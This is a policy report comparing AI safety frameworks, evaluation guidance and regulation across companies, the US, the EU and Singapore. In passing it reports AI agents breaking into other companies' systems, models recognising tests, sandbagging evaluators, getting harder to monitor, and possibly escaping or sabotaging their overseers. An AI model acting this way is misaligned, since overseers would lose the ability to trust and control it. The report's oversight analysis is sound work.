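A company's framework sets out what it has promised to do with its next model, unlike a report, which covers what it did with an existing one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' promises against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

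Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would get 54%.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could most easily borrow practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling a chief risk officer. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" major steps such as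 pausing development, without saying clearly who could order them.

Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, and their criteria build on a risk-management proposal that one of them co-wrote, so the percentages partly measure agreement with SaferAI's view of good risk management. They scored whether a written commitment exists, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, so a careful company that promises little would score badly. The comparison with competitors is more persuasive than the absolute scores because it uses commitments that at least one company has accepted.

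Companies have revised their frameworks since the study. Google's April 2026 version added a glossary, more detail on risk management and a description of its internal governance. That description is one paragraph and names no committee or officer, so at least one of the study's criticisms still applies.

### Fixed thresholds or an overall argument

Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the greatest risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity, and to derive from it rules that pair a test score with a safety standard. The hacking company might promise that if its model scores above 72%, it will release the product only after a red team has spent 200 hours without finding a way to extract working attack code. Otherwise, it would have to pause. The main advantage is that outsiders would notice if the company later raised the 72% or cut the 200 hours.

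Nobody knows what probability of disaster corresponds to a test score of 72%. Tests also become saturated, and attackers find methods that nobody anticipated when the rules were written. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective judgement, and it may not choose specific safeguards until a model reaches a threshold. A safety case can include evidence that a fixed rule would leave out, such as how many people will have access to the model.

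Safety cases usually rest on one of three claims: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would contain it, or it is unlikely to attempt harm. The first is the simplest to test, but companies lose the ability to make it as models improve, as Google has begun to with Argon. They then have to rely on the other two, for which the evidence is less certain because models can recognise tests.

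thezvi sees developers moving towards overall assessments and thinks this works only in a company with a strong safety culture. In thezvi's view, the large laboratories' practical decisions have seemed reasonable so far, but none of them is willing to commit to anything.

One of Google's rules shows the risk of leaving so much of the release decision to judgement. To determine whether a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google compares it with a world without generative AI, so the baseline stays fixed. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that a competitor's public model is equally capable and less well protected. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for acceptable risk.

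Companies can combine the two approaches by deciding in advance which test result will require a safety case, and then judging that case on its arguments. Google's framework already has roughly this structure. It would constrain Google more if outsiders could see the alert thresholds and knew who made the decision.

### Testing before internal use

Google promises a full capability assessment before a model's first external release, but does not promise one before its own staff start using the model. It also runs checks on versions in development. Once a model reaches certain thresholds, Google requires a review before "high-risk" internal uses such as automating AI research. For misuse thresholds, it requires safeguards against harmful use only for external release.

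The exemption for misuse is reasonable because employees are few and have passed background checks. It would make less sense for a model that might escape, sabotage its overseers or be stolen, since all of these can happen without a public launch. An unreleased research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in. Google's engineers were already using Argon in their daily work when the company announced it.

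A company might judge its strongest model too dangerous to release and let only its own staff use it. Customers could not misuse the model, but it could still escape or sabotage its overseers. If the company required a full assessment only before external release, it might never do one, even while the model wrote the company's code and ran its experiments.

Staff have to run a model to test it, and fully assessing every version would take weeks that developers don't have. Supervised internal use also produces evidence that artificial tests cannot. A company could therefore widen access in stages. It could run quick tests in a sealed sandbox before giving the model any tools, and complete a full assessment before letting it reach the internet, change important code or work unsupervised. California's SB-53 already requires large developers to cover internal use in their published frameworks.

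## The United States: voluntary guidance and voluntary commitments

A handful of states, including California, have laws on this subject, but the federal government has no comparable law and relies on voluntary arrangements. NIST publishes advice on testing, CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. These arrangements could work together, with NIST describing how to test, companies testing that way and auditors checking that they did. But the documents seldom refer to one another, and none of the federal ones requires a company to use NIST's methods.

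### The risk framework and the generative AI profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, released in January 2023, is voluntary general guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the company with the hacking model, governing would include deciding who can stop a release, and mapping would include writing the threat model. The 130 exercises would come under measuring, and the filters under managing. The framework leaves the choice of tests and pass marks to the organisation.

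In July 2024, NIST published a companion for generative AI, known as AI 600-1, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required. The companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), applies the general framework's four functions to generative models. It lists 12 risks, from help with weapons to invented facts, and its suggested actions deal mainly with four matters, including testing before release.

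NIST limited the list to risks for which it already had evidence and left out speculative risks from future systems. The 12 risks therefore don't include a model acting outside its operators' control, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in the incidents disclosed in July 2026. AI 600-1 also cites studies in which language models gave little more help than a search engine with planning biological attacks. Those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so this part of the document is a poor guide to current models.

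President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but AI 600-1 remains available. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the general framework. The instruction does not mention AI 600-1, but three of the 12 risks in that document cover similar topics: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. The civil-rights groups that want NIST to give discrimination more weight are therefore asking for the opposite of what the White House requested. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described the framework as under revision.

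NIST's tasks under the Action Plan also included supporting the science of evaluating AI models and maintaining evaluations related to national security, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). These tasks place no duty on developers.

### Turning a draft into a standard

Guidance can gain force by becoming a consensus standard. Since March 2025, NIST has been trying to speed this up with "zero drafts", which are detailed proposals that it writes with public input and then hands to a standards body. One of the first two concerns testing. NIST's *Outline* (2025) and the project's web page describe the route it would take:

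1. NIST publishes an outline and collects comments.
2. NIST writes a full draft and revises it after further comments.
3. NIST submits the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
4. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and the international AI subcommittee, ISO/IEC SC 42, accepts it, the subcommittee's members negotiate the final text. NIST then has no more influence than any other contributor.

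The testing draft was still an outline on 30 July 2026, more than ten months after comments were due. According to NIST, the other zero draft, on public documentation for models and datasets, had reached the second step by then. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that one of six task groups in NIST's consortium of outside organisations is working on the testing draft.

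Even a finished standard would contain little about how to run a test. NIST thinks testing methods are changing too quickly to standardise, so it plans a general framework of concepts and processes, with a summary of current methods in an appendix. The detailed advice in AI 800-2 would remain voluntary.

Agreed terms would still help auditors. The outline distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Suppose the company specifies that its filter must block 1,000 known attack prompts, and the filter blocks them all. It passes verification, but it fails validation if a red team can get attack code by rewording the prompts, because its purpose is to stop criminals. A report that the filter "works as specified" would be true but would mislead readers about whether it stops them.

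### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI's agreements with AI developers give the government direct access to their models. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

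According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of that announcement, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, access that many outside evaluators lack. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

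The figure of 40 evaluations is better evidence of how active CAISI is than of how closely it scrutinises models. NIST's announcement does not break the figure down by model, length of access or result, and it does not mention any release that a developer delayed because of CAISI's findings. Some of the evaluations took place after release. The announcement also does not cite the risk framework or AI 800-2, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI follows NIST's advice when it tests these models.

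CAISI's roles are also in tension. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the centre's new name, describes it as both industry's main point of contact in government and an evaluator of industry's products. The centre is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These roles are a reason to publish its measurements, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

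### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that set up a second route for government testing, limited to models' hacking abilities. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early.

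The government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the administration had dropped a stricter version two weeks earlier, after complaints from industry. The signed order rules out using the programme to create any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

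The longest review under the order is 30 calendar days, or about 21 business days, which is roughly the same as the EU Code's 20 business days. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer the government three days and still participate.

It is also unclear how many models the order covers. David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump adviser, wrote that it was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not for incremental versions. This limit is not in the order, and CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes it as Sacks's account of discussions with the White House. If the NSA applied it literally, it could miss gradual progress. Four new versions that each repaired 5 percentage points more of the faulty attack code would add up to a 20-point gain, though none of them would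 be a step-change. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem, and the order does call for one.

The order's only link to NIST is a requirement to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director. It doesn't name CAISI or cite any NIST guidance. The public therefore can't tell how closely, if at all, the government's most consequential tests of hacking ability follow NIST's advice.

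### The dispute over the unpublished framework

On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to discuss the voluntary framework that the order called for. The administration completed the framework that month but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

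On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework. The signatories of the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), range from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but want it to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation. They give three main reasons:

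- The public cannot hold the government to account for a review whose rules it hasn't seen.
- Sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could let the large ones shape regulation in their own favour.
- Congress is working on AI legislation and needs to know how the existing process works.

The letter also warns that the process could give the government the power to deny the public access to a model. The June order rules out a formal power to do this. Informal pressure is a more realistic concern, since a company that wants government contracts may not want to release a model against officials' advice. Secrecy would make this pressure hard to detect.

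A columnist at Semafor gives the best public case for secrecy. The columnist argues that the government has little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real use is to give officials early notice of new hacking abilities. Officials could use these abilities for attack and defence, and would want to keep them private anyway. Secrecy also helps prevent contamination, in which test material ends up in a model's training data.

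These are good reasons to classify the test items, the results and perhaps the threshold, but not to hide which developers the process applies to, how long a review lasts, or what officials do when a model does badly. NIST's AITE programme already keeps its test data secret while explaining how it runs the tests. If the methods are immature, publishing them would let outside researchers point out the faults.

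### The White House Accord

The most recent federal step moves the checking to the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects it with the recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. As quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it commits each company to four layers of control:

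- **Internal controls** that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
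- **An independent committee of the board** that oversees this work and receives the auditors' reports.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty or penalty, and no agency supervises it. According to its text, turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that President Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023.

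Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have both signed the Accord and made testing agreements with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but are not among the five companies whose agreements CAISI has announced. Microsoft has an agreement, but its chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

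According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the Accord does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what qualifications auditors need, how they should test, what they must report, whether anyone outside the company will see the results, or what the board committee must do about a serious finding. None of the Accord's four layers mentions NIST. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development.

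On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to having "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have its board committee review compliance by then.

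This timetable lets a company hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will use. It also leaves little time for an audit before the board's review. Even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes weeks, so some committees may have only the company's own account when they meet.

### State laws

State laws, by contrast, are binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. In the framework, they must explain how they test for catastrophic abilities, what thresholds they use, how they use outside evaluators and how they manage risks from internal use. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say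 how far outside evaluators were involved. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice. It does not prescribe a test or a pass mark, or require an outside audit. The requirement doesn't name AI 800-2 or any other NIST document, so developers have some freedom to decide which guidance is relevant. Even so, it gives NIST's work a clearer route into legal duties than anything in the June order or the Accord. A finished international standard on testing would also fall within the requirement.

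New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Later amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, and its main requirement is a published framework. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the Accord's first deadline.

The federal government has threatened to challenge such laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and the Department of Justice set up a task force to contest them in court. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) named SB 53 and the RAISE Act as possible targets but noted that the task force had not yet sued anyone. In October, Crowell & Moring still said developers must comply with state requirements. States have meanwhile added more laws. Illinois requires safety audits,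 and California has passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors.

Congress could replace these laws or extend them to the whole country. In June, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", its term for writing recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation.

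### Whether an auditor has a standard to use

An audit compares what a company does with a set of criteria. Suppose the company with the hacking model had signed the Accord and hired a security firm as its auditor. The firm could find some of its criteria in existing documents, but would have to get others from its client:

| What the firm needs | Closest US source | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A list of harms to cover | The Accord | Names areas of risk but not how much harm is too much |
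| A test method | NIST's drafts on benchmarks and uplift studies | Neither is final, and the Accord requires neither |
| A pass mark | The company's own framework | The company sets it and may not publish the score; the NSA's threshold is classified |
| Rules on access and independence | AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard | Does not bind developers |
| A duty to publish | SB 53 | Covers summaries of risk assessments, not the auditor's report |

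The Accord asks auditors to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, a narrower task than judging whether its models are safe. An auditor could use the company's written policies as criteria and check whether the company ran its tests on schedule, someone answered each alert, and bad results reached the board. Such an audit would have some value, since a competent auditor might have noticed the dismissed alert and the unused monitors at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

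But a company with weak policies can easily pass this kind of audit. If one company promises to pause if its model scores above 72%, another promises only to "consider appropriate measures", and both keep their promises, both will get a clean report. A reader who sees only the reports would think the companies equally safe. The White House's December statement makes the auditor's job even less clear by describing it as monitoring "model safety". To do that, the auditor would have to test the models and decide what score is acceptable, and neither the Accord nor the statement gives a method for doing so.

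The Mondaq analysis defends the Accord's flexibility by arguing that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing will age better than detailed technical rules. This is reasonable for test methods, and NIST makes a similar argument about its zero draft. But it doesn't apply to independence, access or publication, for which other industries have had workable rules for decades. The six companies could settle these points in the minimum standards due on 31 January. They could adopt AEF-1's conditions for evaluators, require auditors to name the guidance they followed and explain any departure from it, and publish at least a summary of each audit.

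## The European Union: evaluation as a legal duty

In the European Union, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models have had a legal duty to evaluate them since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect this duty. The AI Act itself contains little about how to evaluate models. Most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice.

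### Which models the law covers

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models of this kind. These providers must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
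- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over. California's threshold in SB 53 is ten times higher.

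A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, so it knows early whether the duties will apply. If its model meets the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission, but it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter worry that the threshold will soon cover too many models. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggest hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ within a few years. They want the Commission to consider raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, or giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

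Raising the training-compute threshold would be simple, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. AISI's hacking tests showed that a model can also become considerably more capable after training if it is given a larger token budget. Measuring capability would capture this, but a company would have to run some of the tests to find out whether the rest were required.

### What signing the Code changes

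Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act until a European harmonised standard exists. Signing does not protect the company from investigation, and only compliance with a harmonised standard creates a formal presumption that it has met its duties under the Act.

Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

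### The risk cycle

Suppose the company with the hacking model has signed. Before releasing the model in the EU, it must complete a full assessment:

1. **Identify.** The company must consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for others, such as risks to fundamental rights, and writes scenarios for each risk it identifies.
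2. **Analyse.** It evaluates the model, gathers other evidence such as records of past incidents, and works out how the harm could happen. It then estimates the probability and severity, though a rating as coarse as "moderate" is enough.
3. **Decide.** It compares the result with risk tiers it has defined in advance. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company also needs a safety margin for further progress, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail.
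4. **Mitigate and reassess.** If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and returns to the first step. It may not go ahead with the release until it has judged the risk acceptable.

Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen beforehand, such as after a certain amount of training. It must update its assessment if something undermines its conclusion, for example a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable.

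The company also sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the day of release. The report must justify the decision to proceed, describe the safety margin, and state what would make the justification fail. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The regulator gets much of what outside readers could not find in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon. The company publishes only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

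The Code does not set a pass mark. If the company decides that its model becomes dangerous at a score of 90% on the attack-code exercises, the AI Office can ask why the company did not choose 75%, but cannot cite a threshold from the Code.

### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the quality standard for evaluations in a full assessment. They must have internal validity and external validity, and be reproducible:

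| Quality | Meaning in the Code | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are as accurate as possible within the test setting | Use enough exercises, keep them out of the training data and read the transcripts |
| External validity | Results can stand in for behaviour outside the test | Record how the practice servers differ from real, defended ones |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions | Give the AI Office the exercises, code and settings |

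The chapter's glossary suggests many of the same techniques as NIST and the International Network, but as examples rather than requirements.

When eliciting a model's capabilities, the company must at least match the skill of the attackers in its scenario. If it expects criminals to spend weeks refining their prompts, an afternoon of testing with the default settings is not enough. It must also match the tools and scaffolds that customers are likely to use. Finally, it must minimise the risk that the model deceives evaluators during tests, including by deliberately underperforming, although evaluators still have no reliable way to rule this out.

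Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A member could show these with a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. Teams must have adequate access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its internal activity. They also need enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that lower the score.

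While the Code was being drafted, Paskov and colleagues proposed in the EU policy paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) that evaluations should have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability, which is roughly how easily a test can be used in other settings. Appendix 3 uses the first three terms but leaves out portability, though elsewhere the chapter encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. A company can therefore meet the standard with tests that suit only its own models, which makes companies harder to compare.

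All three terms are common in experimental research, so the overlap does not show that the drafters took them from the paper. The chapter does not cite the paper, although it mentions a RAND report on protecting model weights.

### How vague the standard is

Much of the chapter depends on the phrase "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. It defines "best practice" as the methods that providers accept as the best available. The standard therefore depends partly on the behaviour of the companies it is supposed to govern. A company also cannot be sure in advance whether, say, 10 million tokens per attempt is enough to meet the standard.

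But a precise rule could have been worse. If the drafters had fixed the budget at 2.5 million tokens in 2025, companies could now comply while missing much of what their models can do. The Code instead requires companies to record why they chose a method, so that the AI Office can challenge the choice. The chairs also asked the Commission to issue continuing guidance and review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

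Testing methods keep changing. This is a good reason to word the rules on tests flexibly, but a weaker reason to let each company define acceptable risk, because the amount of harm a society will tolerate does not depend on testing techniques.

### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

Signatories must have both their own staff and independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The outside evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. A strict reading of this could exclude a testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer. Outside evaluators are entitled to access, information and time under the same standard as the company's own team, including the guideline of at least 20 business days.

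A company is exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, provided it started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies, one risk at a time, if:

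- the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- the company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

This exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but sampling error can make a more capable model look similar to the existing one. Suppose the reference model can repair 80% of all exercises like those in the hacking test, and the new one 85%. If each attempted a separate set of 130, the new model would score no higher than the reference about one time in six. With 1,000 exercises each, this would happen less than one time in 500. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for such errors but does not specify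 a width.

Leading AI companies are pushing for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. They don't necessarily object to outside testing, but the Frontier Model Forum has described its practical problems: leaks, delays and a shortage of qualified evaluators. The Code addresses leaks by requiring evaluators to have security procedures and protect confidential information, and it addresses the shortage by exempting companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. It does less about delays, since 20 business days is a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months.

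Industry could help standardise how evaluators run tests. It should have less say over whether outsiders can test models at all, because developers have an obvious interest in that decision.

The duty is also less strict than it looks. OpenAI has signed the Code, but SecureBio had only four days to test its Astra model. This does not prove a breach, because the 20 days are an example rather than a fixed minimum, and OpenAI may have given other evaluators longer. The AI Office would need to examine such a case.

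### The Commission's new powers

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos.

The Commission can now demand information and access, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million.

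Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the same access as the company's own employees. It can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

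These powers are much stronger than CAISI's, but the AI Office still prefers technical discussions with companies and keeps its formal powers for cases where those are not enough.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers in late August, when it sent companies requests for information. The best-supported date is 24 August, which appears in both *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026). Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, but Boursorama's report of the announcement, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*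 (2026), does not say when the requests were sent.

Many of the Commission's requests were about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that those about safety went to some developers of the most advanced models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how much access these companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, how they monitor models after release, and how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing the models. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

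By October, the Commission had publicly said that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their agents' break-ins. In November, it asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Such requests come before any formal investigation and do not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

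The companies may argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and some of the agents ran unreleased models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

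If the courts disagree, the Commission could have little power over an unreleased model until its developer decides to sell it. The Code goes somewhat further, since signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. But it requires a full assessment only before release, so it leaves much the same gap for internal models as Google's framework does.

### Calls for firmer enforcement

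In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and their co-signatories urge EU leaders to enforce the Act fully. They want the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results.

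There is a stronger case for checking companies' evaluations than for imposing quick penalties. A company that honestly reports an alarming result should not be worse off than one that ran a weak test and found nothing, and the AI Office can distinguish the two only if it can examine their tests. The Office could start by rerunning a sample of the evaluations in a Model Report.

The AI Office may not have enough skilled people for this. Before enforcement began, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the safety unit. Forty people supervising 15 providers would be fewer than three per provider. If hundreds of models crossed the compute threshold, the Office would have to ignore most of them or examine them all superficially.

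The Commission can appoint independent experts to help. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert.

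## Singapore and China: toolkits and pass marks

American and European rules on evaluation focus on the most capable models. Singapore and China have also written detailed guidance for everyday products, such as a shop's chatbot. Singapore publishes voluntary tests and lets each organisation choose its own pass mark. China's national standard sets the pass marks and supports a filing that many providers must make before launch.

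### Singapore's catalogue and sandbox

Singapore started by surveying existing tests. *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), from the AI Verify Foundation, sorts tests of large language models (LLMs) into five categories: general capabilities, capabilities in fields such as law and medicine, safety and trustworthiness, extreme risks such as hacking ability, and undesirable uses such as disinformation. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency.

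Most benchmarks in the survey were in English, and their definitions of toxic or biased language were largely Western. Few tests covered particular industries. Evaluators had no agreed methods, so two of them could get different results for the same model. The foundation found no tests for some extreme risks, including deception and resistance to being shut down. Researchers have since built tests for both.

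The foundation also recommended a baseline of five attributes to test before releasing an LLM for any use: bias, factuality, toxic language, robustness to unexpected or hostile inputs, and data governance (here, whether the model repeats its training data). It left out consistency between attempts, partly because a creative-writing tool should vary its answers. That is a weak reason, because the baseline also applies to medical chatbots, which should answer consistently.

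The foundation suggested tests for each attribute because they were comprehensive and easy to run at scale, but warned that it was not endorsing them as reliable or valid. The test for leaked personal data, which uses emails from the energy company Enron, shows why the warning was needed. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so the test relies on the assumption that it included these emails. A model that had never seen them would pass, even if it readily repeated other people's private messages.

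On 31 October 2023, IMDA and the foundation opened the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, a programme for trying out tests on real products. IMDA's *First of its kind Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox for Trusted AI* (2023) announced that more than ten international participants had joined. They used the catalogue as a shared starting point. Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA launches experimental AI platform to reveal cultural gaps in current landscape* reported that one aim was to find where tests for particular fields and cultures were missing.

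### From models to applications

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (AI Verify Foundation, 2024) includes testing and assurance as one of nine parts. The others are accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, security, content provenance (showing where material came from), safety research, and AI for the public good. Singapore's later work on evaluation adds detail to the part on testing and assurance.

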